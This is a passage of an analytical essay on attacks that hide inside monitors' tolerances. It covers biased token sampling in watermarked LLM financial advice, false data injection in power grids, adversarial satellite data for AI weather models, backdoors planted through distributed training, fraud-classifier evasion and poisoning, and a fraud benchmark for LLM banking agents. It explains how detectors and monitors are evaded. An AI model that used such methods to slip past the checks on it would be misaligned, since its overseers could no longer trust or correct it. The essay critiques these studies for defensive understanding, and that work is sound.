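A monitor needs some tolerance to limit false alarms, but the tolerance applies only to the quantity it measures. The lender may have to accept any overall approval rate between 1.8% and 2.2%, but it doesn't have to accept every rate from a particular loan broker. Suppose the attacker gives all the extra approvals to one broker, who submits 1% of the applications. The overall rate rises from 2.0% to 2.2%, but the broker's own rate rises from 2% to 22%. Someone who knew which broker to watch and what rate to expect could notice this after about a dozen of the broker's applications. To evade this check, the attacker would have to spread the approvals over many brokers.

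Whether an attacker can succeed while staying inside the range depends on the goal. An attacker who wants approval for one large loan needs only one decision, and counting approvals will not reveal it. Getting hundreds of approvals requires sustained manipulation, which gives the lender more data.

Being unable to narrow the range is a more serious problem than having too little data. A lender that knows the honest rate can make up for a shortage of data by collecting more over time. If the lender does not know the honest rate, the range stays as wide as before unless someone can explain part of the variation, for instance by comparing only applicants with similar incomes.

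"Tolerated range" is also ambiguous. It can mean the outputs a particular monitor accepts or the outputs an honest system could produce. A manipulation can pass the monitor and still be far outside what an honest system could produce.

### Favourable words in financial advice

*Invisible Manipulation Channels in AI-Assisted Financial Advisory* (Yao, Li et al., 2026) argues that an attacker can bias a language model's financial opinions in a way that auditors of its text cannot practically detect. The attacker controls the software that draws each token from the model's probabilities. At a randomly chosen share *a* of the steps, this software multiplies the probability of favourable words, such as "stable" or "upgrade", by a factor *b*, but only if those words are already plausible under the model's probabilities.

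The team tried this on Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, with 50 prompts about credit and 50 about investments. The baseline was unmanipulated text with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that shows which system wrote it. When the attacker knew how the watermark worked, the share of favourable words nearly doubled, from 1.2% to 2.2% of tokens in the credit answers and from 1.3% to 2.5% in the investment answers. The watermark remained intact, and the team reports that none of six detectors flagged the manipulated text.

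Yao and colleagues estimate that raising a company's credit rating by one notch could save it $2.5 million to $7.5 million a year on $1 billion of debt. Their experiment showed control over wording, but they did not test whether the extra favourable words would change a rating.

Their mathematical case rests on an upper bound for the divergence between manipulated and honest text at each token:

*D* ≤ *am* ln *b* + ln(1 + *a*(*b* − 1)*m*)

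Here *m* is the number of favourable words that are plausible at that point. In the paper, a manipulation counts as hard to detect if the bound is below 0.5 nats. The paper's result of 0.41 for *b* = 2, *a* = 0.15 and *m* = 3 is wrong, because the two terms are 0.31 and 0.37, which put the bound at about 0.68, above the limit. Lowering *a* to 0.1 would fix this by reducing the bound to 0.47, but the maximum boost to each word would then be 10% instead of 15%.

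A bigger problem is that such a bound guarantees little. The paper calculates the minimum sample as ln(1/α)/*D*, where α is the false-alarm rate. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the minimum is five tokens at a divergence of 0.68 nats and six at the paper's limit of 0.5 nats. The true divergence may be much smaller than the bound, and an auditor would then need far more text, but the bound doesn't establish this. The bound approaches zero as *a* does, but so does the boost to the favourable words.

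The measured word rates are more informative. An auditor who knows that the honest rate is 0.012 needs about 900 tokens to detect a rise to 0.022, using the same formula as for the lender, or roughly 1,000 with a standard correction for small counts. A thousand tokens, or two answers of 500 tokens each, would contain about 12 favourable words from the honest system and 22 from the manipulated one.

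That figure is too low, because the formula treats tokens as independent and favourable words tend to cluster. If clustering made the counts five times as variable, the auditor would need about 5,000 tokens, or ten answers. The auditor may also not know which words the attacker chose. Checking 1,000 word lists, with a correspondingly stricter alarm threshold for each, would take three to four times as much text as checking one. A bank that produces hundreds of reports could supply enough text in either case.

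None of the detectors fired, even in the strongest settings that Yao and colleagues tried, where the attacker's chosen words made up between 45% and 50% of the text. This is apparently because none of the detectors counts favourable words. They appear to be the six described in *Blind PRNG Hijacking* (You, He and colleagues, 2026), which introduced this way of biasing watermarked text. Those six measure how high the chosen tokens rank among the model's options, how far the overall distribution has moved, how predictable the text is (in three related ways) and how often it repeats phrases.

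You et al. argue that stricter thresholds would flag honest text as well. That may be true of the quantities their detectors measure, but an auditor who knows the target words can measure how often they appear. In the paper's main experiment, the attack raised those words from 22% of the text to 62% while staying within the tolerance of six detectors. An auditor who also knew the honest rate could detect a rise of that size in about ten independent tokens.

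The auditor's difficulty is establishing how often favourable words appear without manipulation. That rate depends on the model, the prompts, the companies under discussion and the state of the markets. For example, favourable words should become more common when borrowers' finances improve. You and colleagues measured a rate of 22% in unmanipulated text, but they also describe 37%, the rate after they applied a defence, as within the natural range for common financial vocabulary. If both rates can occur without manipulation, the rate can rise by a factor of about 1.7 without an attack, nearly as much as the increase in the credit and investment answers.

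A bank that runs the model on its own computers can estimate the normal rate by putting the same prompts through a clean copy of the software. Detecting a rise from 0.012 to 0.022 this way would take about 2,100 tokens from each copy, assuming tokens are independent, which is slightly more than a test against a known rate would need. A bank that buys answers from a cloud provider usually has no clean copy, although outside tests of commercial model services can sometimes substitute for one. Otherwise it has to rely on its old reports, which reflect different companies, market conditions and perhaps model versions. If the attack began before the bank started keeping records, the old reports are biased too, and the manipulated rate will look normal.

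## Manipulation kept within measurement error

Staying within a monitor's tolerance helps an attacker only if the change still achieves something. Yao and colleagues' experiment on financial advice did not establish whether it does. Power grids and weather forecasts offer better evidence because researchers can calculate how a change in the measurements alters the result.

### False readings that agree with each other

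Grid operators estimate the state of a network, meaning the voltages at its connection points, from meter readings that contain small errors. In a simplified linear model,

*z* = *Hx* + *e*

where *z* is the list of readings, *x* the unknown state and *e* the errors. The matrix *H* describes how each reading depends on the state, given the wiring and the properties of the lines. There are more readings than unknowns, so the operator can check them against each other. The operator finds the estimate x̂ that fits the readings best by least squares, then calculates the residual *r* = *z* − *H*x̂, the part of the readings that the estimate doesn't explain. An alarm goes off if the residual is longer than a threshold.

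In 2009, Yao Liu, Peng Ning and Michael Reiter showed that an attacker can change the estimate without changing the residual. *Data-Driven False Data Injection Attacks Against Power Grids* (2020) includes a short proof. The least-squares estimate is x̂ = (*H*ᵀ*H*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*z*, so the residual is *r* = (*I* − *K*)*z*, with *K* = *H*(*H*ᵀ*H*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ. Multiplying out gives *KH* = *H*, and therefore (*I* − *K*)*H* = 0. In honest operation the residual depends only on the errors, because the term in *x* vanishes. If the attacker adds *a* = *Hc* to the readings, for any vector *c*, that term vanishes too:

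*r*ₐ = (*I* − *K*)(*z* + *Hc*) = (*I* − *K*)*z* = *r*

x̂ₐ = (*H*ᵀ*H*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ(*z* + *Hc*) = x̂ + *c*

The estimate is now wrong by *c*, which can be as large as the attacker likes.

Suppose three identical lines connect towns A, B and C in a triangle. In the linear model, the flow from A to C equals the flow from A to B plus the flow from B to C. The meters read 51 megawatts on A–C, 30 on A–B and 20 on B–C, a mismatch of 1 megawatt that ordinary meter error could explain. An attacker who adds 10 megawatts to both the A–C and A–B readings gets 61, 40 and 20, and the mismatch is still 1. Adding 10 megawatts to the A–B reading alone would have raised it to 9.

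The false readings in this attack match what an unattacked grid would produce in a different state, so the operator cannot detect the attack from the readings alone, however many they collect. Measurement error has little to do with this. Even with perfect meters, the mismatch would be zero both before and after the attack, so lowering the threshold would not help.

The attacker needs control of the right meters. With *m* meters and *n* unknowns, an attacker who controls *k* meters needs a nonzero *c* for which *Hc* is zero at all the others. That gives *m* − *k* equations in *n* unknowns, which always have a nonzero solution if *k* is at least *m* − *n* + 1. The triangle has three meters and two unknowns, so two meters are enough. In a large grid, an attacker may need fewer meters than this, because each reading depends on only a few connection points. The operator can prevent the attack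 by protecting enough meters to determine the whole state, because every nonzero *c* would then change at least one protected reading.

The attacker also has to know *H* or find a substitute. Apart from measurement error, untampered readings lie in the space that the columns of *H* span, and *Data-Driven False Data Injection Attacks Against Power Grids* estimates that space from past readings. Any error in the estimate puts some of the false data into the residual, so this version of the attack is not perfectly hidden.

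Real grids carry alternating current, and their equations are not linear. If *z* = *h*(*x*) + *e*, the attacker can add *h*(x̂ + *c*) − *h*(x̂), and the shifted estimate fits the false readings as well as the old one fitted the true readings. To do this, the attacker must know the current estimate as well as the equations. Later attacks require less knowledge. *Targeted False Data Injection Attacks Against AC State Estimation Without Network Parameters* (2021) describes one that needs no line parameters. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, generate false readings from data and the general form of the equations, and conclude that operators need defences beyond checking whether readings are consistent. A demand forecast could be one such defence, because it limits which states are plausible. The attacker would then have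 to keep *c* within the forecast's margin of error.

### Extreme weather from small changes

The grid attack works regardless of the size of the errors. Weather forecasting is a more direct test of whether manipulation can hide in noise, because the attacker has to keep the changes small.

GenCast, a weather model from Google, uses the two latest states of the atmosphere to predict the state 12 hours later, and repeats this step to forecast further ahead. Each state contains more than five million values on a global grid. These values are estimates produced by data assimilation, which combines observations, about 90% of them from satellites, with a short-range forecast based on earlier data. Meteorologists call the error in that forecast the background error.

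*Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) considers an attacker who controls one of about 100 weather satellites and has a full copy of the model. The attacker could be a saboteur or the country that operates the satellite. For each weather variable, the attacker's changes must average zero across the grid and may increase the noise by at most 0.25%, measured against the standard deviation of the background error.

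The paper's abstract describes the attack as changing less than 0.1% of the measurements, but the experiments make small changes across the whole grid. The figure appears to be the growth in the total error. Because the variances of independent errors add, a 0.25% growth in the total error's standard deviation would allow the attacker's changes to have a standard deviation about 7% as large as that of the background error.

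To find the changes, the attack calculates how a slight change in each input value would affect the forecast at the target. It adjusts all the values in the direction that moves the forecast toward the attacker's goal, scales the changes back to the limit and repeats this 50 times. The calculation is harder than for most models because GenCast starts each prediction from random noise and refines it in 40 steps. Imgrund and colleagues approximate those 40 steps with two.

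The test covered 100 places chosen at random from the world's 1,000 most populous urban centres, each with a random time in 2022. For each place, the attack altered the data from two days earlier to produce a false forecast of extreme wind, heat or rain. "Extreme" meant beyond the 99th percentile of the largest yearly departures from normal conditions. On average, extreme wind and heat each needed a noise increase of about 0.08%, and extreme rain less than 0.05%. At the 0.25% limit, the attack raised the forecast wind speed by an average of 30.7 metres per second, the temperature by 24.6 °C and 12-hour rainfall by 221 millimetres.

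The attack could also hide real events. It removed the rain forecast for Cyclone Amphan (2020) from the target region and moved the predicted landfall of Hurricane Katrina (2005) away from New Orleans. But when the team hid part of the 2006 European heat wave, the altered forecast showed 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea, which a forecaster would probably have questioned. The team suggests that aiming for a specific temperature, instead of the lowest possible one, would avoid this.

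### A variance test with no stated false-alarm rate

Imgrund and colleagues then estimated how often a chi-square test for variance would detect the smallest changes that produced an extreme forecast. The test raises an alarm if the total error in the data is larger than it should be. They assumed that the honest variance is constant and that the defender knows it exactly. For comparison, they adapted two older attacks on the same type of model, AdvDM and DP-Attacker, which need larger changes to reach the same goal.

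| Detection rate (share of attacks) | Wind | Temperature | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imgrund and colleagues' attack | 3.07% | 2.96% | 0.20% |
| DP-Attacker | 95.04% | 45.85% | 95.33% |
| AdvDM | over 99.99% | 99.92% | over 99.99% |

The paper doesn't give the test's false-alarm rate, and a test that flags 3% of attacks would be useless if it also flagged 3% of honest states.

The results imply an upper limit on the false-alarm rate. Added noise can only make a test for excess variance more likely to raise an alarm, so the false-alarm rate can't exceed the detection rate. If the team used the same threshold throughout, the false-alarm rate was at most 0.20%, and the test flagged wind attacks at least 15 times as often as honest states.

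The low detection rates are partly the result of a strict threshold. If the false-alarm rate was 0.20% and all the wind attacks were about equally noticeable, loosening the threshold to a 5% false-alarm rate would raise the detection rate for wind from 3% to about 26%. A forecasting centre with two new states a day would then get a false alarm about every ten days, which might be acceptable if an alarm leads only to a closer look.

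A real defender would not know the honest variance so precisely, and day-to-day variation of more than 0.08% would hide the attack. The paper calls its assumptions a best case for the defender, but that is true only for tests that measure total variance. A different kind of test might do better.

### From the experiment to a real satellite

The attacker in the experiment has several advantages that a real one might lack, starting with access to the model's weights. Developers have published the weights of many leading weather models, including GenCast, but could stop doing so. Attacks without the weights usually need many queries, but a forecasting centre runs its model only once per time step. Imgrund and colleagues estimate that even 1,000 queries, a low number for such attacks, would take 500 days at one every 12 hours. An attacker could instead train an imitation on the model's published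 forecasts, but this would also be slow.

The experiment also changes the finished grid, whereas a satellite operator controls only some of the observations that go into it. Assimilation would mix the false observations with data from other satellites, balloons, aircraft and ground stations, which could blur the calculated pattern. The team argues that its noise limit allows for this, but did not run the attack through an assimilation system. The attack algorithm also takes the states it alters as input, and a real attacker would have to predict them.

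Finally, the attacker has to keep altering the data until people act on the forecast, because a later update could correct it. Every altered state gives the defender more evidence. If the test pooled ten independent states and had a 0.20% false-alarm rate, it would detect the wind attacks about 62% of the time, again assuming that the honest variance is known exactly. Imgrund and colleagues point out that repeated changes could also help the attacker, since each state carries forward information from earlier ones and smaller changes might add up.

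Other researchers have since steered forecasts from different models. *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* (2025) diverts the track that Google's GraphCast predicted for Hurricane Maria. Froelich and Engelke (2026), in *Exploring Adversarial Attacks in AI Weather Models*, also controlled cyclone tracks in GraphCast, but the altered forecasts had unrealistic gradients of temperature, wind and geopotential (a measure of the height of pressure levels). A forecaster could look for such gradients, but GraphCast's unaltered forecasts are already somewhat blurred and the attacks mainly made the blurring worse, so this check would also need a tolerance for normal blurring.

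*FABLE* (Deng, Galib and colleagues, 2025) tested three general-purpose anomaly detectors on altered inputs to a version of FourCastNet, a weather model from Nvidia. Isolation forest detected 95% of the inputs altered by the paper's own attack, local outlier factor detected 53%, and a method based on principal components detected 7%. The paper recommends more sophisticated methods such as isolation forest. It gives no false-alarm rates, but about 65% of each detector's alarms were correct. If the test set contained equal numbers of altered and unaltered inputs, the three detectors would have flagged about 51%, 30% and 4% of the unaltered ones. A detector that flags half of all unaltered inputs would be of little use to a forecasting centre.

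So far the threat is experimental. Nobody has observed such attacks in operational systems, according to Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic (2026) in *Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems*, a white paper prepared for the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They expect an attack to take substantial expertise and sustained effort.

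### Malicious updates during training

An attacker can use the same approach during training. In distributed learning, many computers, called workers, train copies of a model on different parts of the data, and a central server combines their updates. Honest workers' updates differ because their data differ. Some servers ignore outliers, a defense based on the assumption that a harmful update must be far from the rest.

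Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, showed that this assumption is wrong. Their attacker controls some of the workers and uses those workers' data to estimate the mean and standard deviation of each parameter across all updates. Every corrupt worker then sends the same update, in which each parameter differs from the mean by a fixed number of standard deviations. If 24 of 50 workers are corrupt, the malicious value becomes the median once two honest workers are further from the mean in the same direction. Baruch et al. calculate that this would work with a shift of up to 1.75 standard deviations.

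In one experiment, about 20% of 51 workers were corrupt and shifted each parameter by one standard deviation. The model was a small image classifier with about a million parameters, which reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack. The loss depended on how the server combined the updates:

| How the server combines updates | Relative loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Krum: use the one update closest to its neighbours | 66% |
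| Bulyan: select updates with Krum, then average the values near the median | 52% |
| Trimmed mean: average the values near the median | 45% |
| Plain average of all updates | 28% |

Krum did worst because it treats closeness as a sign of honesty. An honest update typically differs from the mean by about one standard deviation in each parameter, in random directions. A malicious update that differs by one standard deviation in every parameter is therefore no further from the mean than an honest one. It also has several identical copies at distance zero, which make it look like the most typical update. Plain averaging did best because the honest majority diluted the shift, but it offers no protection against a single corrupt worker that sends an enormous value.

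Reduced accuracy might alert the server's operator, so Baruch and colleagues also planted backdoors, corrupting 24% of the workers and making much smaller changes. The trigger was a bright square in the corner of an image. In a model that reads handwritten digits, the backdoor worked on at least 99.9% of marked images under all three defences, while accuracy on normal images fell only from 96.1% to 95.3%. In the harder image task, it worked on 81% to 95% of marked images, but accuracy on normal images fell by between 4 and 8 percentage points. An operator training a new model might not notice even that larger drop, because there would be no earlier result to compare it with.

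The defences tested all examined each round of training separately. A server that kept a running average of each worker's updates could detect a constant shift more easily, because random honest deviations would partly cancel over many rounds and the shift would not. After 25 independent rounds, a shift of one standard deviation per round would equal five standard deviations of the average. Averaging would work less well if each worker always trained on the same unusual data, because its honest deviations would persist too. An attacker could also respond by varying the shift. *Trusted AI in Multi-agent Systems* (2022), a survey of distributed learning, describes the field as an arms race in which new attacks soon evade each defence.

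### Small changes in the same direction

The weather and training attacks both make many small changes that push the result in the same direction, while the defender checks only their overall size. A simple calculation shows why this works.

Suppose a forecast is the sum of a million measurements, each with an independent error whose standard deviation is 1. The errors mostly cancel, typically moving the forecast by about 1,000, the square root of a million. An attacker who raises every measurement by 0.03 moves it by 30,000, which is 30 times as much. A test of the errors' overall size adds up their squares, which total about 1,000,000 without an attack, with a standard deviation of about 1,400. The attack adds only 900 to this total, so a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect it about 16% of the time.

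If the same small changes had random signs, they would move the forecast by only about 30. A model can therefore tolerate random noise well and still be easy to steer. *Forecasting Fails* (Arif, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this contrast in FourCastNet. The model's average forecast over many runs hardly moved when its developers added random noise to the starting conditions, but optimised changes pulled it towards a chosen target. Averaging would hide some of the effect of random noise. Deng and colleagues avoided this problem by using the best of several random attempts as an attack. For FourCastNet's temperature forecasts, the random attack changed the inputs about eight times as much as one of the optimised attacks, yet missed the target forecast by about 60 times as much.

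A defender who knew the attack's direction could do far better than a test of size. In the example, the sum of the errors would be 30 standard deviations from zero. The defender could check a million directions, with an alarm threshold of a little over five standard deviations for each, and still detect the attack easily. For weather, the directions might be those that would most increase the forecast wind at each major city. Imgrund and colleagues did not test this kind of detector. It would be less powerful in practice than in the example, because real errors are correlated and sometimes line up by chance, and because an attacker might choose a direction the defender had not listed. Smirnov (2024), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Random Samples*, derives exact limits for a related problem, in which an attacker sees normally distributed data and then shifts some of the values by a fixed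 amount. Whether detection is possible depends on the size of the shift and how many values the attacker changes.

The grid attack also relies on coordinated changes, but they don't need to be small because changes of the form *Hc* leave the residual unchanged.

An attacker needs many inputs for small changes to add up. If errors are independent, the effect of the attack relative to honest noise grows with the square root of the number of inputs. Raising a million measurements by 0.03 standard deviations each moves the result by 30 times the usual noise, while doing the same to three measurements moves it by only about 0.05 times. The Fraud Detection Handbook's example model has only fifteen inputs, so a thief can achieve little through small changes. The thief usually has to change one or two inputs by a large amount, for example by spending 20 euros instead of 180, and rely on honest customers'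 payments varying just as widely.

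## Evasion of fraud classifiers and banking agents

A bank calculates most of a fraud model's inputs from past payments, so a fraudster can't make many small changes to them directly and can influence them only by making more payments. Standard attack algorithms don't account for this limit. They might produce impossible inputs, such as a customer whose number of payments stays at three while the total rises and the average falls.

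In 2020, Carminati, Santini and colleagues tested three such algorithms in *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, assuming an insider who could write the calculated features directly into the bank's system. Two of them fooled the target model about 98% of the time or more, but only 16% of the altered transactions also fooled other detectors. An outsider would also have to find real payments that produce the desired features, which may not exist.

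How much these limits protect a bank depends on the data. In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) attacked neural networks trained on public financial data. In a set of Lending Club loans, the instalment has to match the loan's other terms. The team first ran a standard attack and discarded the impossible records afterwards, which left an average of 3.7 successful ones. An attack that obeyed the rules from the start and changed only fields that a borrower can influence produced 2,832. A lender that ran only the first test would think its model far safer than it is. On a set of online payments, however, restricting the attack to fields that a customer controls removed most of the danger.

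Payment fraudsters also have to practise on the live system and risk losing cards, though few people will ever look at their payments. The main question is how they find out what the model will accept.

### Twenty extra clicks on Taobao

A detector is easiest to attack when the attacker can see its scores. *Securing the Deep Fraud Detector in Large-Scale E-Commerce Platform* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2019) tested the neural network that the Chinese shopping site Taobao used to detect fake purchases, which dishonest sellers pay for to push their products up the rankings. Some of the network's inputs are counts of how often the buyer has interacted with each product category in the past month, for example by putting an item in the shopping cart. A fake buyer can easily raise these counts by clicking.

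The test set contained 300,000 real purchases, of which about one in 31 was fraudulent. Guo and colleagues measured average precision, the area under a plot of the share of alarms that are correct against the share of frauds caught. A random ranking would score about 0.03 here, and the network scored 0.892. Its score fell to 0.434 with up to 20 well-chosen extra interactions per fraud, and to 0.238 with up to 30. The lowest score was 0.205, under a different limit on the changes.

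Twenty interactions are few for an honest shopper. Among buyers with recorded interactions, honest purchases came from accounts with an average of 208 in the past month, and fraudulent ones from accounts with an average of 377. Adding 20 still let 54% of the frauds that the network had previously caught in this group evade it. For buyers with no recorded interactions, the figure was 85%. The added interactions also make these buyers look more normal in general, since only 3.9% of honest purchases came from such inactive accounts.

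Among the fraud studies, this comes closest to manipulation hidden in honest variation. As with the weather forecasts, the direction of the changes matters more than their size; randomly chosen interactions had little effect.

An attacker needs a lot of information to choose the right additions. The paper's search algorithm compares the fraud scores of many possible additions before choosing each one. Guo and colleagues call this a black-box attack because it doesn't require knowledge of the network's design. But it does require the scores, and a fake buyer would normally learn only whether a purchase had counted.

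### Practising on a substitute

An attacker who can't see a fraud classifier's scores can build a substitute model and test transfers on it first. In the main experiment by Carminati and colleagues, the attacker trains a random forest as the substitute, using an older set of transfers from the same bank. Malware on the victim's device reveals a month of the victim's past transfers. The attacker chooses an amount to steal and looks for a time of day when the transfer would seem ordinary, then drops the transfer if the substitute flags it.

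The data combined real customers and their genuine transfers with synthetic frauds. The older set contained about 549,000 transfers. The later set contained about 471,000, and the team used it to train and test the bank's detectors. The simulated bank checked the 1% of transfers with the highest scores. Attackers used one of three strategies, aiming for 20 transfers of €2,500, 10 of €10,000 or 5 of €15,000 from each victim. The table covers attackers who knew nothing about the bank's detector, and its ranges span these strategies.

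| Detector | Ordinary frauds caught | Disguised frauds caught | Victims with at least one fraud caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 96% | 37–40% | 68–93% |
| XGBoost (another tree ensemble) | 94% | 13–20% | 26–69% |
| Active learning (retrained on analysts' feedback) | 90% | 16–46% | 36–100% |
| Neural network | 87% | 11–15% | 22–44% |
| Logistic regression | 46% | 0–2% | 0–5% |
| BankSealer | 12% | 5–25% | 6–26% |

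BankSealer, the system the bank used, missed nearly all the disguised frauds in one strategy, but it had also missed 88% of the ordinary ones, so the disguise explains little of this failure. Carminati and colleagues had kept the settings of the bank's analysts, who tended to distrust only transactions from foreign countries. The random forest is a better test of the attack. Its detection rate per transfer fell from 96% to less than half that.

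The forest's detection rate was much higher per victim than per transfer, because the attacker had to get every transfer through to avoid detection. With the €2,500 strategy, the forest missed 63% of transfers but caught at least one from 93% of victims. Attackers made about 12 transfers per victim, so if the misses had been independent, the bank would have caught at least one from more than 99% of victims. Some customers must therefore have been easier to impersonate than others.

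Carminati and colleagues concluded that the attack would be too risky, because a thief had at best about a one-in-three chance of robbing a victim without being caught by the forest. That assumes a flagged transfer can be traced to the thief. If the money goes to an account in somebody else's name, the thief may lose only access to the victim's account. But the paper's estimates of stolen money are too high for a bank that freezes accounts, because they include transfers that got through after the bank had caught one from the same victim.

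Knowing how the bank calculated its features or having its training data made little difference to how well attackers did. An attacker with a complete copy of the detector was never caught, but had to give up many of the planned thefts. Against the random forest, only 31% to 39% of the planned thefts went ahead.

### Six frauds in a live system

Success against a model in the laboratory may not carry over to a live system. In the Sony study *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021) used 1,000 German loan applications and treated the 300 rejected ones as frauds. They trained a tree ensemble to flag any application with an estimated risk above 19.2%. At this strict threshold, the model caught 82 of about 90 bad applications in the test set but also flagged roughly half of the good ones.

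Off-the-shelf versions of three attack algorithms failed on all 82 cases. They were designed for models that choose the more likely of two answers, so they stopped as soon as the risk fell below 50%. After the team gave them the real threshold, all three succeeded every time, even when they were barred from altering four fields that an applicant could not change. One attack succeeded by changing only the status of the applicant's checking account, which lowered the estimated risk from 27.5% to 12.7%.

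Cartella and colleagues also assumed that people would read some of the applications, which is more plausible for loans than for card payments. They guessed which ten of the twenty fields a reviewer would check and set the attack algorithm to penalize changes to those fields more heavily. For one of the three attacks, this cut the number of altered fields that a reviewer would check from 592 to 214.

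The team then repeated the process on an unnamed fraud-detection system in commercial use. They used a substitute model to prepare 44 altered frauds and submitted them. The system gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the original fraud, but it accepted only six automatically, an attack success rate of 13.6%. With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 27%. Even 6% might be worthwhile for a fraudster who can submit many applications at little cost, though less so for one who needs a new stolen card after every failure.

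### Learning from declined payments

The attack program that Lunghi and colleagues built in 2025 uses reinforcement learning and doesn't need the classifier's scores, a substitute model or any stolen data apart from the cards. It draws the values it controls from a bell-shaped distribution, submits the payment and receives a reward of 1 if the payment goes through and 0 if it doesn't. It then shifts the distribution towards values that have worked.

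Over 4,000 simulated payments, the program averaged a success rate of 97% against the neural network and 28% against the random forest. Over the first 300, the rates were 80% and 24%, so the program learned quickly against the network but hardly at all against the forest. A much simpler attack that drew random values from the range seen in 1,000 genuine payments succeeded against the forest 26% of the time.

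The number of failed payments differs just as much. In the first 300 payments, the program failed about 60 times against the neural network and about 228 times against the forest. If each failure used up a card, few fraudsters would have enough cards to continue against the forest.

Much of the forest's strength came from inputs the attacker couldn't set. When Lunghi and colleagues let the program control every input, including the histories, its success rate over 4,000 payments rose to 75%. The neural network had the same histories and was still easy to fool, so collecting them doesn't protect a bank unless the model uses them well.

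The team also used a real set of about 250,000 card payments from 2013. Its features are anonymised, so the team picked at random which ones the attacker could control. When the program controlled a quarter of the features and half were hidden from it, it succeeded 64% of the time against a forest and 96% against a neural network. These figures are a rough guide at best, since a real fraudster doesn't control a random quarter of the features.

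Two simplifications affect the results in opposite directions. The data contained equal numbers of frauds and genuine payments. The forest's figures imply that it flagged about 4% of genuine simulated payments, or about 3,000 false alarms a day at a bank with 70,000 payments. A real bank would have to raise the threshold, which would let more of the attacker's payments through. But the program gets an immediate and accurate answer after each payment. A fraudster would learn more slowly from a system like the one Dal Pozzolo and colleagues described, where a payment can go through and still lead to a blocked card later.

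### Raising the stakes over several months

A fraudster who gets some transfers through can use them to change the model. Paladini, Monti and colleagues simulated this attack in *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (2023), a study from the same university in Milan as Carminati's. The attacker begins with transfers small enough to pass. When the bank later retrains its model on its own records, these transfers count as genuine, and the attacker then tries larger amounts. The most cautious attackers raised the amount by no more than €2,500 at a time. Unlike in the 2020 study, the bank protects a victim's account as soon as it flags one fraud.

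The bank eventually flagged between 55% and 91% of the attacks by people with limited knowledge of its system. By then, many had been running for some time, some for a couple of months. The average amount stolen ranged from about €42,000 to €388,000, depending on the set-up. Attackers with full knowledge of the system went unnoticed and took up to a million euros from thirty victims.

*Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, also from 2023, judged poisoning a minor threat because fraudsters could hardly inject enough payments to matter. The attackers in Milan needed far fewer payments because they only had to change how the model treated a small group of customers. Some of the effect may not depend on retraining, because once an account has sent €1,000 to a stranger, a transfer of €1,500 looks less unusual for that customer.

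### Missed fraud and unnoticed manipulation

All of these studies measured missed fraud. Guo and colleagues counted frauds that the network ranked too low, while Cartella and Lunghi counted attempts that the system accepted. Carminati and Paladini counted detected "attacks", but they meant that the bank had flagged at least one of the fraudulent transfers, not that anyone had noticed the substitute model or the poisoning.

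Whether anyone would notice the manipulation itself depends largely on its pace. If the program built by Lunghi and colleagues made its 4,000 payments in one day, they would be nearly 6% of the traffic at a bank with 70,000 payments a day, enough that a monitor of the scores might react. Spread over a year, they would be about one payment in 6,400. Paladini and colleagues similarly note that poisoning can be so slow that a bank would see a drop in its model's performance only after a long time and many fraudulent transfers. They add that the usual defence of removing outliers from the training data doesn't work, because the attacker designs the transfers to resemble the victim's normal behaviour.

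But an attacker who makes eleven payments a day learns slowly, and the bank may have retrained the model by the time a useful pattern emerges.

### Training on disguised frauds

A bank can prepare for disguised frauds through adversarial training, which means creating its own disguised frauds and adding them, correctly labelled, to the training data. At Taobao, the retrained network's average precision stayed at 0.859 or higher under every attack that Guo and colleagues tried, even with up to 50 extra interactions per fraud, and was 0.89 on unaltered purchases. Taobao has used the method since its shopping festival in November 2018, so the vulnerable network in the study was out of date when the paper appeared.

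Paladini and colleagues had more mixed results with a similar defence. Against attackers with limited knowledge, it reduced the average amount stolen by 32% to 96%, and sometimes stopped the attack completely. It also increased false positives by 13% to 83%, depending on the model. The defence helped less with one type of detector, the active-learning system, and sometimes made things worse. For a bank whose investigators are already busy, an 83% increase in false positives could cancel out the benefit.

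In 2026, Zeng and colleagues again found that adversarial training was the strongest of the defences they compared. Clipping extreme input values was unreliable, as would be expected if the attacker's values aren't extreme.

Good results after adversarial training can still be misleading. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) tested a model that predicts which peer-to-peer loans will default. Its AUC was 0.906 on unaltered data and about 0.87 under three optimised attacks. Random noise lowered it slightly further, to 0.865, so the attacks can't have been very strong. After training on one of them, the model scored 0.975 on loans altered by that same attack but only 0.902 on unaltered ones. Altered loans should not be easier to judge than unaltered ones, so the model had probably learned to recognise traces left by that attack. An attacker who used another method might not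 leave them.

### Fraud by conversation

A bank can also let customers make requests to an agent, a language model that looks up accounts and carries out tasks such as resetting a PIN or moving money. A fraudster can then divide a fraud into requests that each look ordinary, without having to guess a threshold.

*FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026), which is unrelated to Zeng's benchmark of the same name, simulates such calls. Its synthetic bank has 125 fictional customers, 698 internal policy documents and 17 tools for the agent. Pai and Xian work at LeanMCP, a company that sells software for AI agents. They wrote the frauds by hand, and a small language model, GPT-5.4 Nano, plays the caller.

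In one scenario, the caller admits that some money is another party's payroll and later asks for a transfer between two accounts with the same owner. The transfer would be fine if the agent had not heard the admission. In others, a caller gives the correct recovery code immediately after a nearly correct one, or asks to raise a cash-machine limit to $10 above the maximum.

The main part of the test has 90 tasks, nine for each of ten types of fraud. A further 17 chained tasks spread the fraud over a longer series of steps. Each agent attempted each task once.

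| Agent | Main tasks resisted (of 90) | Chained tasks resisted (of 17) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 60 | 9 | 64.5% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 54 | 8 | 57.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 53 | 4 | 53.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 49 | 4 | 49.5% |

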